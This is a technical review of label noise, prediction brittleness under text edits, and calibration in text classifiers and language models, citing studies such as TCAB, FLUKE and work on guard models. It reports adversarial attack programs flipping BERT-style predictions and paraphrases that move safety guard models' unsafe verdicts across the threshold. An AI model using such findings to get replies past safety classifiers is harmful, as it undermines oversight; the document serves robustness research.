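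A model is more likely to learn wrong labels from automatic edits when the damaged texts are distinguishable from genuine ones. Deleting "not" from the negative review "The film is not good" leaves ordinary praise labelled negative, but many genuine reviews with similar wording are labelled positive. Deleting "not" from "The plot does not work" leaves "The plot does work", a less common phrasing. If most training texts with "does work" come from such deletions, the model can learn to treat the phrase as negative. A similar pattern arises on a smaller scale when many copies inherit a wrong label from their parent text.

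Early versions of a model offer less protection against patterned errors. *NoiseBench* (2024) studied models that find names of people, places and organisations in text. The models learned general rules first and memorised simulated errors much later, but they began to fit real errors immediately.

Li and colleagues found a similar difference in photographs of 1,000 species. They changed 40% of the labels, either to a random species or to one fixed species from the same broad group. After two passes, the model already predicted 22.6% of the wrong labels that followed the fixed rule, but only 0.2% of the random ones.

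Confident learning, which uses out-of-sample scores, also did worse on patterned errors. On images from 100 classes, its AUC was 0.97 when 60% of the labels had random errors, but 0.69 when 40% were switched to a fixed similar class. The gradient-allocation score still reached 0.94 on the patterned errors, perhaps because it does not depend only on the model's predictions. Nobody has shown that the gradient-allocation score has the same advantage on faulty text edits.

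Patterned errors can also reduce accuracy more than random ones. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, trained a small model called Laya to choose among named options, such as the departments that could handle a customer's message. A language model had written and labeled all the texts. They changed 20% of the training labels, either at random or to the option that models trained on the original labels most often confused with the right one.

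| Training labels | Accuracy | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.9% | 93% |
| 20% changed at random | 83.5% | 71% |
| 20% changed to a confusable option | 79.4% | 72% |

Average confidence was almost the same with both kinds of noise, but accuracy was 4 points lower with confusable errors. Each noisy result comes from a single training run. Khan and Misri also used the test texts to decide which options were confusable, which may have exaggerated the difference slightly.

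### BERT under random and realistic noise

The older finding that BERT withstands label noise came mostly from experiments with random errors. Zhu and colleagues replaced 70% of the labels in AG News, which has four topics, and BERT's accuracy fell only from 94.4% to 85.5% when they kept the best version of the model. The small drop is less surprising given that the correct topic was still the most common label. It kept 30% of the labels, while the wrong labels were split equally among the other three topics, at about 23% each. The loss also separated right from wrong labels well, with an AUC above 0.90.

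The loss separated wrong labels from right ones much less well on the Hausa and Yorùbá headlines labeled by keyword lists. Zhu and colleagues suggest that BERT fits the wrong labels about as fast as the right ones because the errors depend on the text. Keeping the best version of the model did not help on Hausa either, where accuracy was 47.0% with or without this step. In the Hausa dataset, wrong labels greatly outnumbered right ones for the class "Nigeria".

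Agro and Aldarmaki tried to clean these datasets by removing headlines with a high out-of-sample loss. They also tested CETA, which trains two classifiers together and relies on the examples where they agree.

| Training data or method | Hausa accuracy | Yorùbá accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 82.7% | 76.2% |
| Keyword labels | 47.0% | 64.7% |
| Keyword labels, high-loss headlines removed | 47.2% | 62.2% |
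| Keyword labels, CETA | 49.3% | 68.1% |

Cleaning lowered the share of wrong labels only from 50% to 47% in Hausa and from 33% to 31% in Yorùbá. The two keyword-label baselines exactly match results from Zhu and colleagues, including the standard deviations, so they are probably reused figures rather than independent confirmation.

The cleaning test was also less demanding than it looks. Agro and Aldarmaki tried only loss thresholds between 6 and 8. A loss of 6 means that the model's confidence in the given label is 0.25%, so even a label with 1% confidence would have stayed in the training set. They chose the threshold using held-out headlines with keyword labels, on which a model scores higher if it repeats the keyword lists' errors. A lower threshold might have removed more wrong labels, but the results of Zhu and colleagues suggest that it would also have removed many correct ones.

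Agro and Aldarmaki also used label errors based on disagreements between human annotators. When 10% of the labels in a set of tweets tagged for parts of speech were wrong, BERT's accuracy fell from 91.0% to 82.1%. On SNLI, the entailment dataset, it fell by only 3 points even with 30% wrong labels. Agro and Aldarmaki suggest that many SNLI labels were already debatable. SNLI also had about thirty times as many training examples, which may have helped. Realistic noise therefore does not always reduce accuracy greatly, and a model's resistance to random noise does not predict how realistic noise will affect it.

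### When the labeller and the model share a cue

A hurried annotator might see the word "masterpiece" in the invented review "Nobody could call this film a masterpiece" and label it positive. A classifier trained on thousands of correctly labeled reviews may also associate the word with praise and give the wrong label a probability of 95%, even if this review was not in its training data.

Chong and colleagues found lower losses for human errors than for random ones, which is consistent with shared cues. Li and colleagues found something similar in photographs that were each labeled by one randomly chosen person. About 62% of the wrong labels were on images that many other people also got wrong, compared with 10% of the right labels. Their method found only 11–18% of the wrong labels on those difficult images, but 39% on the others.

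Automatic labellers can share mistakes too. In Khan and Misri's dataset, a language model wrote a message for each intended answer. A second pass then chose an answer for each message without seeing the intended one, and the researchers kept only the messages where the two answers matched. They point out that this filter cannot remove an error that both passes make.

They later had a model from a different family label the 1,065 test messages, and it disagreed with 3.5% of the existing labels. Laya chose the disputed label about 60% of the time, even though it had not trained on these messages. This shows that agreement between two related models is weaker evidence than it appears. Nobody checked which labels were correct, so we don't know how many errors Laya shared with the model that wrote its training data.

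### When high confidence is good evidence

High confidence is good evidence for a label under these conditions:

- **The model did not train on the text or a near-copy of it.** If out-of-sample scores are too expensive, scores from early in training are a reasonable substitute when the errors are mostly random.
- **The model learned from labels with different errors.** For augmented texts, this could mean training the scoring model only on original texts whose labels people have checked.
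- **The labeller worked independently of the model.** If an annotator saw the model's prediction before choosing a label, their agreement may only mean that the annotator accepted the suggestion.
- **Few labels were wrong to begin with.** Even a good score leaves more errors among the confident labels when the starting error rate is high.
- **People have checked a random sample of the confident labels.** If they find no errors in 300, the true share of wrong labels is probably below 1%. A faulty rule that affects 1% of the texts would appear only about three times in such a sample, so it is worth sampling separately for each type of edit and for texts with negations.

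## Comparing confidence on original and edited texts

Finding brittle predictions takes at least two scores per text, one for the original wording and one for an edited version.

### The paired test

1. Take texts that the classifier did not train on and whose labels people have checked.
2. Choose edits that suit the question, such as typing errors for messages that customers write on their phones. Make several edited versions of each text.
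3. Have people label the edited versions without seeing the original label or the prediction. Drop any that they find unclear and keep those with a changed label in a separate set.
4. Score both versions with the same classifier and the same settings, and save the logits.
5. Note which class the classifier predicts for the original text. Compute the confidence in that class, and its logit margin, for both versions.

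Three measures then describe the effect of the edits:

- The flip rate is the share of pairs in which the predicted class changes.
- The change in confidence is the confidence in the original class after the edit, minus the confidence before it.
- The change in logit margin is the same difference for the original class's margin.

Step 5 uses the same class for both versions because comparing each version's highest probability can understate a change or miss it. If "The film is good" gets 97.1% positive and "The film is decent" only 40%, confidence in the original class has fallen by 57 points and its margin has fallen from 3.5 to −0.4. But the classifier now predicts "negative" with 60% confidence, so the highest probability has fallen by only 37 points. If an edit turned 90% positive into 90% negative, the highest probability would not change.

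The label check in step 3 takes the most work. In *FLUKE* (2025), Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues had GPT-4o make small edits to test texts, then gave each edited text in their classification tasks to four annotators. The annotators first rejected texts that were not fluent or lacked the intended change, then labeled the rest without knowing the original label. For sentiment they could also answer "Neutral", which removed the text from the test. Leaving this check to a language model is riskier. *Reasoning Beyond Labels* (2025) had people and a language model score how clearly edits meant to reverse a message's sentiment did so. The people's score was 0.79 and the model's was 0.98.

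Step 4 keeps the settings the same because scores can change even when the text does not. In *Same Text, Different Prediction*, Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026) trained 180 text classifiers and scored identical texts under different conditions. At full numerical precision, changing the number of texts processed together flipped none of 226,104 predictions. In bf16, a less precise number format, the same change moved one prediction's probability by as much as 56.7 percentage points.

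Padding, which makes all the texts in a batch the same length, had a larger effect on labels. In classifiers based on GPT-2, changing the padded length flipped about one prediction in five, because the padding came before the text and shifted the position of every real word. It flipped no labels in BERT classifiers, where the padding came after the text. An edit that adds a word can change the padded length, so without a baseline, a flip caused by padding could be mistaken for an effect of the edit. Scoring the unedited texts twice, with two different batch sizes, provides that baseline. If 1% of predictions flip with no edit, a flip rate of 1.5% after editing is weak evidence that the edits had an effect.

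### What each measure misses

With two classes, the confidence in the original class depends only on its margin *m*:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m}}$$

The next table applies this formula to two invented reviews.

| | Margin before | Margin after | Confidence before | Confidence after | Prediction flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review A | 6.0 | 3.0 | 99.8% | 95.3% | No |
| Review B | 1.0 | −0.5 | 73.1% | 37.8% | Yes |

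Review A's margin moved twice as far as review B's, but its confidence fell by 4.5 points, compared with 35 for review B. A small change in the margin changes the probability by about *p*(1 − *p*) times that amount. This factor is 0.25 at a margin of 0 and 0.0025 at a margin of 6, so the same small change affects the probability about a hundred times more at 0 than at 6.

The change is easier to see in the probability of the other class, which rose about nineteenfold for review A, from 0.25% to 4.7%. An engineer who looked only for large falls in confidence would overlook it. The flip rate doesn't reflect it either, since it includes only predictions that cross the boundary. A low flip rate can therefore mean that the edits barely affected the classifier, or that they affected it a lot but most texts started with large margins.

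The margin shows the change in both reviews, but its scale differs between models. If one classifier's logits are all twice as large as another's, its margins also change by twice as much, although the two make identical predictions. The share of the original margin that an edit removes is more useful for comparing models. Editing removed 50% of the margin for review A and 150% for review B. A prediction flips when this share passes 100%, and dividing all the logits by a temperature leaves the share unchanged.

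Accuracy alone is a poor substitute for any of these measures. Suppose a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 reviews right, and label-preserving edits turn 60 right predictions wrong and 50 wrong ones right. Accuracy falls only from 90% to 89%, but 11% of the predictions have flipped. *perturber* (2026) reports a real case in language models tested on multiple-choice questions. Inserting easily confused words left each model's accuracy almost unchanged but changed about fifty of its answers.

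With more than two classes, a flip can also replace one wrong answer with another. In *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1-Nano both changed about 19.5% of their answers under one type of edit. Accuracy fell by 6 points for Qwen2.5-7B and by 8 for GPT-4.1-Nano, which changed more right answers to wrong ones.

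### Why one edit does not measure the distance to the boundary

The decision boundary is where two classes tie for the highest logit. One edit halved review A's margin, but the next might move it by 0.1 or by 7, so we can't infer that a second edit would flip the prediction.

A simple bound shows how much the logits must change. If an edit changes no logit by more than ε, the original class's logit falls by at most ε and its strongest rival's rises by at most ε. The margin therefore falls by at most 2ε, and a flip requires:

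$$m \le 2\varepsilon$$

Kasa and colleagues use this condition for changes in settings, and *FragileFlow* (2026) proves it for changes in the input. For review A, some logit must change by at least 3.0 before the prediction can flip. The bound would guarantee robustness if we knew the largest change that any acceptable edit could cause, but testing one edit shows only the change it causes.

Texts with the same margin can also differ in how much an edit changes that margin. Replacing "good" removes all the praise from "The film is good", but it may barely change the margin of a review with five other compliments, even if both texts start at 3.5.

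Larger edits also don't always do more harm. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) made two edited versions of each French text. The heavily edited version kept all the changes in the lightly edited one and added more. For Gemma-3-27B, one of their six language models, accuracy fell less with the heavier typing errors than with the lighter ones, even though average loss was higher with the heavier errors.

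Testing more edits finds more brittle predictions. If each of ten edits has an independent 5% chance of flipping a prediction, there is a 40% chance that at least one will. Attack programs go further and search for edits that flip the prediction. Asthana, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *TCAB*, ran twelve attack programs on classifiers based on the pretrained models BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, with up to 500 tries per text. On the film-review sentences of SST-2, the programs flipped between 30% and 94% of the correct predictions they attacked. A flip rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the tester chose the edits and how many versions of each text they tried.

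### Four cases

An edit may or may not change the correct label, and the prediction may or may not change with it. If the original prediction was right and there are two classes, the combinations are:

| | Prediction stays the same | Prediction changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct label stays the same** | Robust | Brittle |
| **Correct label changes** | Unresponsive | Correctly responsive |

A classifier is brittle if its answer changes from positive to negative when "The film is good" becomes "The film is decent", and unresponsive if it still answers "positive" when the text becomes "The film is not good". Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, call texts that expose brittleness "fickle" adversarial examples and texts that expose unresponsiveness "obstinate" ones.

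A test that contains only label-preserving edits cannot show whether a classifier changes its prediction when the correct label changes. A classifier that answers "positive" to every text would have a flip rate of zero and look perfectly stable. Edited texts whose labels changed are therefore worth keeping.

Otmakhova and colleagues combine both faults in one score. For each of *N* pairs, *o* is 1 if the model is right on the original text and 0 if it is wrong, and *m* is the same for the edited text, judged by its own correct label:

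$$U = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |m_i - o_i|$$

With two classes, a pair adds to *U* exactly when the label or the prediction changes, but not both. The score also counts pairs the model gets wrong before the edit and right after it, because the model's answer still depends on an irrelevant detail of the wording. It does not count pairs the model gets wrong both times, so it has to appear alongside accuracy. Reporting the two kinds of edit separately also helps, because a single total can hide that a model rarely makes one mistake but often makes the other.

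### Paired confidences in TCAB

TCAB contains 1.5 million edited texts, each of which flipped a correct prediction. Three of its six datasets are about sentiment and three are about abusive language. Asthana and colleagues publish some examples with the confidence in the predicted class. The next table restates these figures as the confidence in "negative", the original class, and its margin. The two originals are "the acting is amateurish" and a longer review whose author is "dissatisfied with the movie as a whole".

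| Version | Correct label | Confidence in "negative" | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| "amateurish" (original) | Negative | 63.7% | 0.6 |
| "amateurish" → "amateirish" | Negative | 17.9% | −1.5 |
| "amateurish" → "enthusiastic" | Positive | 37.7% | −0.5 |
| "dissatisfied" (original) | Negative | 89.2% | 2.1 |
| "nevertheless" → "neverthelwss" | Negative | 4.5% | −3.1 |
| "dissatisfied" → "satisfied" | Positive | 15.6% | −1.7 |

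All four edits flipped the prediction, but only the flips caused by the two typing errors were mistakes. Changing "amateurish" to "enthusiastic" reverses the meaning, so the prediction should change. In both examples, the typing error moved the margin further than the change of meaning did, so we can't tell which edits preserved the label from the flip or the size of the margin change.

These are hand-picked examples, but crowd workers found the same mixture in a larger sample. Only 48% to 52% of the edited sentiment texts kept their original label, depending on the dataset, compared with about 81% of the edited abuse texts. The sentiment figures may be somewhat too low, because five workers rated each text on a five-point scale, and a text from the two-class film-review datasets counted as losing its label if its median rating was neutral. The workers didn't rate the original texts, some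 of which might also have failed this test. Only 43% of the SST-2 texts edited by TextFooler kept their label, far below the 92% agreement that Jin and colleagues reported between people's labels for the original and edited texts.

Even so, a researcher who treated every flip in these sentiment datasets as a fault would probably greatly overestimate brittleness. TCAB also leaves out edits that failed to flip a prediction, so researchers cannot use it to measure how often predictions stay the same after an edit, or how far their margins fall when they do.

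### When training against one fault worsens the other

Classifiers can be very confident both when they wrongly change a prediction after an edit and when they wrongly keep it. Chen and colleagues give examples from a BERT model that detects duplicate questions. The model judged two questions about the difference between analog and digital systems to be duplicates, with 92.2% confidence. When "digital" was changed to "digitized" in one question, it judged them not to be duplicates, with 92.3% confidence. When "difference" was changed to "sameness" in one question instead, the correct answer changed, but the model still judged them to be duplicates, and its confidence rose to 97.6%.

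Chen and colleagues then tested whether training against brittleness makes a model less responsive. SAFER replaces words in the training texts with random synonyms and keeps the labels, so the model learns to give the same answer for many similar wordings. They attacked the trained models in two ways. The synonym attack tries to change the prediction without changing the correct answer. The antonym attack replaces one word with its opposite and succeeds if the prediction stays the same. The table shows the success rate of each attack, so lower is better.

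| Task | Model | Synonym attack, normal training | Synonym attack, SAFER | Antonym attack, normal training | Antonym attack, SAFER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | BERT | 36.6% | 10.6% | 57.5% | 63.3% |
| | RoBERTa | 30.9% | 10.0% | 55.9% | 67.2% |
| Paraphrase | BERT | 21.2% | 4.8% | 44.9% | 50.1% |
| | RoBERTa | 18.9% | 4.9% | 40.5% | 46.1% |

SAFER made the models much less brittle and somewhat less responsive in all four cases, while accuracy on unedited texts fell by at most 1.6 points. Chen and colleagues' explanation is that training teaches the model to ignore changes that are small by some automatic measure, but such changes can reverse the meaning. Their synonyms were words with similar GloVe vectors, which are lists of numbers based on the contexts in which words appear. Opposites often appear in similar contexts, so some may have been used as synonyms, which would directly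 teach the model to ignore changes of meaning.

The trade-off can be avoided. A2T, which trains on replacements chosen to mislead the model, also lowered the success rate of synonym attacks in all four cases, but its effect on antonym attacks was mixed. For BERT on paraphrases, the success rate of antonym attacks fell from 44.9% to 36.3%. Chen and colleagues' own method trains the model to place a text close to its synonym version and far from its antonym version. With one form of this method, attacks on BERT in the inference task succeeded 25.7% of the time with synonyms and 34.3% with antonyms. Both rates were lower than with normal training, though SAFER protected better against synonym attacks.

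They tested inference (also called entailment) and paraphrase identification, not sentiment classification. They chose sentence-pair tasks because reversing one word is likely to break the relationship between the sentences. The same trade-off seems plausible for short reviews, where one word can decide the label, but these results don't establish it. They also assumed, without checking every case, that each antonym changed the correct answer, so some predictions counted as mistakes may have been right. When they added or removed a negation instead of using an antonym, the trade-off appeared for paraphrase identification but was not significant for inference.

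### Fragility scores for texts and words

Testing many edits of every text is slow, so some researchers look for a score that predicts which texts are brittle. Datta, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Geometry matters*, calculate how much a classifier's output probabilities would change if the list of numbers that represents the text shifted slightly. The score, λ<sub>max</sub>, is the largest eigenvalue of the Fisher information matrix, and it describes the effect of a tiny shift in the most damaging direction. With two classes it works out as:

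$$\lambda_{\max} = p(1-p)\,\lVert \nabla m \rVert^2$$

Here ∇*m* is the gradient of the margin, and its length measures how fast the margin can change as the input changes. The score is high if the confidence is close to 50%, if the margin is very sensitive to the input, or both. If two texts have equally sensitive margins, the score of a text with 73.1% confidence is about 80 times as high as that of a text with 99.8%.

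Datta and colleagues tested the score on 1,000 Yelp reviews. They repeatedly replaced about a tenth of the words in each review with words that have similar vectors, and recorded how often the prediction flipped. The correlation between the score and the share of flips was 0.30 for one type of classifier and 0.38 for two others. These correlations are modest, since even 0.38 accounts for only about 14% of the variation. The score would help an engineer decide which texts to test first, but the engineer would still need to run the test.

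They also measured each text's distance to the decision boundary by shifting its representation in the most damaging direction until the prediction flipped. Texts with high scores tended to need smaller shifts, with correlations between −0.36 and −0.41. This distance is easier to define than one measured in words, but a point in the representation space may not correspond to any real sentence.

A low score does not necessarily indicate robustness. Datta and colleagues describe texts with low scores as "easy", but the classifier kept its prediction on some of them even after several words were replaced with their opposites. In one negative review, "worst" became "best" and "poorly" became "brilliantly", and the classifier still predicted "negative". The rest of the review remained hostile, so its correct label is debatable, but the unchanged prediction looks at least as much like unresponsiveness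 as robustness. There is less evidence for BERT, because the score took a lot of computation and Datta and colleagues examined only a few examples.

Fragility can also be a property of a word. Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024), in *Single Word Change is All You Need*, define κ for each word in a classifier's vocabulary. It is the share of correctly classified texts whose prediction flips when that word replaces some other word in the text. They then define ρ, a measure of the whole classifier's robustness, as 1 minus the average κ over the vocabulary *V*:

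$$\rho = 1 - \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{w \in V}\kappa(w)$$

Suppose there are four reviews and a vocabulary of three words. If "dull" can flip three of the reviews, "online" can flip one and "the" can flip none, their κ values are 75%, 25% and 0%, and ρ is 67%.

Xu and colleagues tested a BERT classifier of film reviews by trying every word in every position, which took 115 hours on one graphics processor. 95% of the words could each flip at least 12.4% of the reviews, and the most powerful 0.1% could each flip as many as 49.4%. The classifier's ρ was 83.8%. Some powerful words have no obvious connection with the class they make the classifier predict. In a news dataset, inserting "online" repeatedly changed the predicted class of business stories to technology.

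κ counts every flip, whether or not the meaning survives. Putting "dull" in place of "brilliant" should change a prediction, so an ideal classifier would not have a ρ of 100%. Xu and colleagues therefore ran a separate attack that uses only the 50 words with the highest κ and picks the most natural and similar result. It flipped 93.5% of the correctly classified film reviews, and people judged that 93% of the edited reviews they checked had kept their label. Many of the flips that κ counts may be legitimate, but the powerful words also provide plenty of label-preserving ones.

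Xu and colleagues also trained the classifier on single-word edits with unchanged labels. On a sample of training reviews, their estimate of ρ rose from 86.4% to 99.8%, so almost no single word could change a prediction, even when it should. The model may have memorised those reviews, since ρ rose only from 77.2% to 83.1% on test reviews. Xu and colleagues did not measure how the classifier responded to edits that change the label.

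### Tests on language models

Recent language models still change some answers after trivial edits. Yu and colleagues removed apostrophes or accents from French texts, or replaced letters with their neighbours on a French keyboard. Two language models screened all 4,200 sets of texts for edits that affected the answer, and people checked the doubtful ones and a random sample. The seven tasks included rating product reviews on five levels. The table compares the original texts with the heavily edited ones, in which about 5% of words had lost an apostrophe or 10% had one of the other changes.

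| Model | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, edited | Average loss, original | Average loss, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 74.0% | 72.2% | 0.654 | 0.681 |
| Qwen3-14B | 78.4% | 77.1% | 0.571 | 0.589 |
| Qwen3-32B | 80.7% | 80.0% | 0.506 | 0.529 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 62.4% | 61.1% | 1.123 | 1.130 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 75.9% | 74.7% | 0.789 | 0.806 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 78.7% | 78.0% | 0.873 | 0.897 |

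Within each family, larger models lost less accuracy when the texts were edited, but their probabilities were not more stable. In the Gemma family, the largest model had the greatest increase in loss. Answers that changed from right to wrong were concentrated in the quarter of texts where the two most likely answers were closest in probability before editing. Low confidence on the original text is therefore a useful warning of brittleness, but it misses some cases.

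A model's accuracy at a given confidence can also differ between original and edited texts. When Qwen3-14B was between 40% and 50% confident, it was right 51% of the time on original texts but only 34% of the time on heavily edited ones. Its average confidence within that range was about 46% for both sets of texts.

Otmakhova and colleagues compared fine-tuned models such as BERT with larger ones, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, on six tasks. Fluent changes of grammar or style generally did more damage than typing errors, and negation was especially difficult. Larger models were more robust only to superficial changes, and on some tasks reasoning models were less robust than ordinary language models.

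Language models often keep their answer when a question is negated. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026), models answered a question correctly and then received a negated version that ruled out the original answer. They changed their answer in only 28.9% to 62.6% of cases, depending on the model.

A model's logits can change in response to an edit even when its answer stays the same. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) compares the logits of the right and wrong answers with and without a negation. The models often failed to choose the right answer to the negated prompt, but the difference between the logits still moved in a consistent direction. In the running example, adding "not" might lower the margin for "positive" from 3.5 to 0.8. The prediction would still be wrong, and the flip rate would not show that the classifier had reacted to the word.

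Sentiment may be easier than these tasks. In *Reasoning Beyond Labels*, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4-32k classified messages about as well or better after edits that reversed their sentiment, with scores of up to 0.98 out of 1. Most of those edits changed emotional words, phrases, tone or emoji, which give a model more cues than a single added "not".

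## Whether better calibration means better robustness

A classifier can be well calibrated without being robust, or the reverse, because robustness depends on its predictions and not on its confidence in them. Confidence scores do tend to be less reliable on inputs where the prediction is brittle. Extreme miscalibration can also make a brittle model look robust, so calibration matters when comparing the robustness of two models.

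### Two invented classifiers

Suppose that two classifiers label 100 reviews and a reworded version of each, and that the rewording never changes the correct label.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence on every original | 90% | 99% |
| Originals classified correctly | 90 | 80 |
| Confidence on every reworded version | 60% | 99% |
| Reworded versions classified correctly | 60 | The same 80 |
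| Correct predictions overturned | At least 30 | 0 |
| Gap between confidence and accuracy | None | 19 points |

Classifier A is perfectly calibrated on both sets, because its confidence falls by as much as its accuracy. But rewording makes at least a third of its correct predictions wrong. Classifier B is badly overconfident, but rewording never changes its answers.

Temperature scaling can repair B's calibration. Dividing its logits by about 3.3 lowers every confidence score from 99% to 80%, which matches its accuracy. Scaling could also spoil A's calibration, since a temperature of 0.5 would raise its confidence from 90% to 98.8%. Temperature scaling never changes the predicted class, so the same predictions flip before and after scaling.

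*Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) confirmed this on six guard models, which classify chatbot replies as safe or unsafe. A language model paraphrased each reply, and the flip rate was the share of replies with at least one paraphrase on the other side of the 50% threshold from the original. The table shows expected calibration error (ECE) in percentage points.

| Guard model | ECE before scaling | ECE after scaling | Flip rate, replies scored unsafe (before and after) | Flip rate, replies scored safe (before and after) |
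|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Guard 1B | 28.7 | 18.1 | 79.5% | 1.3% |
| LLaMA Guard 8B | 25.6 | 17.4 | 59.1% | 0.5% |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 4.7 | 5.6 | 67.4% | 4.3% |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 8.7 | 8.7 | 79.7% | 1.5% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 48.4 | 32.2 | 63.6% | 0.8% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 48.4 | 38.5 | 59.4% | 1.1% |

Some of these flips may be legitimate because the paraphrase changed the meaning. For example, LLaMA Guard 8B's safety score rose from 21% to 90% when "Don't let anyone in" was paraphrased as "Prevent any unauthorized access".

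Pinneri and Louizos also write that temperature scaling can reduce flips within a range of confidence, though they explain in an appendix that this comes from regrouping replies. For ShieldGemma, the flip rate among "ambiguous" replies, those with safety scores between 25% and 75%, fell from 50% to 3%. They used a temperature of 5, which turns a safety score of 95% into 64%, so many stable replies moved into the ambiguous group and lowered its flip rate.

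### Brittle inputs are often worse calibrated

Within a single model, robustness and calibration can still be related. A small change to an input near the decision boundary can easily flip the prediction, so the model's confidence there should be low. In an overconfident network, confidence on these inputs remains too high.

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested this idea on image classifiers in *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*. For each test image, they used an attack program to find the smallest pixel change that would flip the prediction, then sorted the images by the size of that change into ten equal groups. Accuracy and confidence were both lower for easily flipped images, but accuracy fell further, so calibration error was generally higher. Calibration error was close to zero for the most robust images. ImageNet, the largest of the three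 datasets, was a partial exception, because the model was relatively well calibrated on the most easily flipped images. Qin and colleagues suggest that the model had overfitted less because it had more training data.

They used the pattern to improve label smoothing, which sets the training target for the recorded class slightly below 100%:

1. Rank the training images by how easily an attack flips an ordinary model's predictions, and divide them into ten groups. Divide a separate validation set in the same way.
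2. Start with a target of 100% for the recorded class of every training image.
3. After each pass through the training data, compare confidence with accuracy in each validation group, and adjust the target *t* for the matching training group:

$$t_{\text{new}} = t_{\text{old}} - \alpha\,(\text{confidence} - \text{accuracy})$$

The number α controls the size of the adjustment. If α is 0.1 and a group has 90% confidence but only 70% accuracy, its target falls from 100% to 98%. The other classes share the remaining 2% equally. Sorting the training images by confidence would not work as well, because a network can become almost 100% confident on nearly all of its training data.

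The next table shows ECE in percentage points on two image datasets, with 10 and 100 classes.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2.49 | 6.11 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.80 | 4.26 |
| Ordinary label smoothing | 1.07 | 2.76 |
| Adaptive smoothing, one group | 1.23 | 2.65 |
| Adaptive smoothing, ten robustness groups | 0.64 | 2.27 |
| MixUp | 0.78 | 1.69 |
| Confidence-calibrated adversarial training | 2.37 | 7.95 |

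Grouping by robustness roughly halved the calibration error on CIFAR-10 compared with a single group, without significantly changing accuracy. It also reduced the error on CIFAR-10 images with added noise, blur and other damage, where the average was 16.7 points with ordinary training, 9.6 with one group and 6.4 with ten.

These results show that knowing which inputs are brittle helps calibration, but not that a more robust model is better calibrated. The last row of the table is evidence against that. It covers a version of adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs altered by an attack to make it robust. This version barely changed the calibration error on CIFAR-10 and increased it on CIFAR-100.

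The argument about the decision boundary should also apply to overconfident text classifiers, but the size of the effect may differ. Unlike pixels, words cannot change gradually, so the smallest change that flips a prediction is harder to define. An engineer could instead group texts by the share of label-preserving edits that flip the prediction, and compute each group's ECE. In an augmented training set, a text whose prediction flips easily may also have a wrong label, a complication that Qin and colleagues did not study.

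Some evidence from language models suggests that paraphrases can improve confidence scores. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) reports that sampling Llama 2's answers to several paraphrases of a question improved calibration without lowering accuracy. Making the sampling more random also improved calibration, but accuracy fell. An answer to a new paraphrase was more informative than another answer to the same wording. A sentiment classifier that labels seven out of ten paraphrases of a text positive could similarly report 70% confidence. This would help flag brittle predictions but wouldn't make the classifier more robust.

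### Whether training for robustness improves calibration

Pinneri and Louizos trained their guard models to give all paraphrases of a reply the same score, without safety labels. ECE fell by 4 to 10 points in four models but rose by about 4 in both Granite models, which had been the best calibrated. The flip rate fell in all six models for replies scored unsafe, but rose in five of them for replies scored safe.

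They describe this as a fundamental connection between consistency and calibration, but consistency alone does not explain the improvement, because the result also depended on which score they chose as the common target. When they used the average of the paraphrases' scores, the models flipped least often on ambiguous replies, yet the average ECE stayed at 27.3 points. When they used the 25th, 40th or 75th percentile, depending on how the scores were spread, it fell to 24.2.

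Studies of image models suggest that the answer also depends on which models researchers compare. In a small set of similar models, *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reproduced an earlier finding that adversarial training improves calibration, with an average ECE of 27.2 points under standard training and 8.8 under adversarial training. In a broad and varied set, adversarial training made calibration worse. Models in that set that resisted attacks were also not significantly better at classifying damaged images, so robustness to one kind of change does not guarantee robustness to another.

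*Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) argues that smoother internal representations make language models more robust and thereby better calibrated. Greater robustness may improve calibration, but robustness training does not ensure it. *Sensitivity Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that adversarial training lowers the worst loss that small input changes can cause, but does not explicitly make confidence match accuracy on the changed inputs.

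In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) tested ten ways of estimating a language model's confidence in its answers, using 11 models and four sets of questions. They found that the stability of the confidence scores when the prompt was reworded was largely unrelated to ECE and other standard measures.

They also simulated 100,000 questions of varying difficulty, with ten answers to each. One confidence estimate used only the difficulty of the question. Its ECE was about 1 point, and it was perfectly stable across answers with the same meaning. But it gave every answer to a question the same score, right or wrong, so it could not help anyone choose between them.

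### How extreme confidence can hide brittleness

Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, showed that overconfidence can make a robustness test misleading. They trained DeBERTa on Rotten Tomatoes, a set of positive and negative film reviews, and attacked it with four programs. TextFooler, PWWS and BAE replace words, while DeepWordBug changes letters.

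They then divided the same model's logits by a very small temperature, which raised average confidence on the original reviews from 97.1% to 99.98%, and repeated the attacks. Finally, they calibrated the overconfident version by temperature scaling and attacked it again. The table shows accuracy under each attack.

| Attack | Ordinary model | Overconfident version | Overconfident version, calibrated before the test |
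|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 31.4% | 37.7% | 31.4% |
| TextFooler | 17.8% | 54.4% | 17.8% |
| PWWS | 20.4% | 59.3% | 20.5% |
| DeepWordBug | 20.1% | 65.6% | 21.6% |

Accuracy on the original reviews was 89.0% in all three cases, because no prediction had changed. TextFooler overturned 80% of the ordinary model's correct predictions but only 39% of the overconfident version's. Edits that could flip the other predictions still existed, but TextFooler failed to find them.

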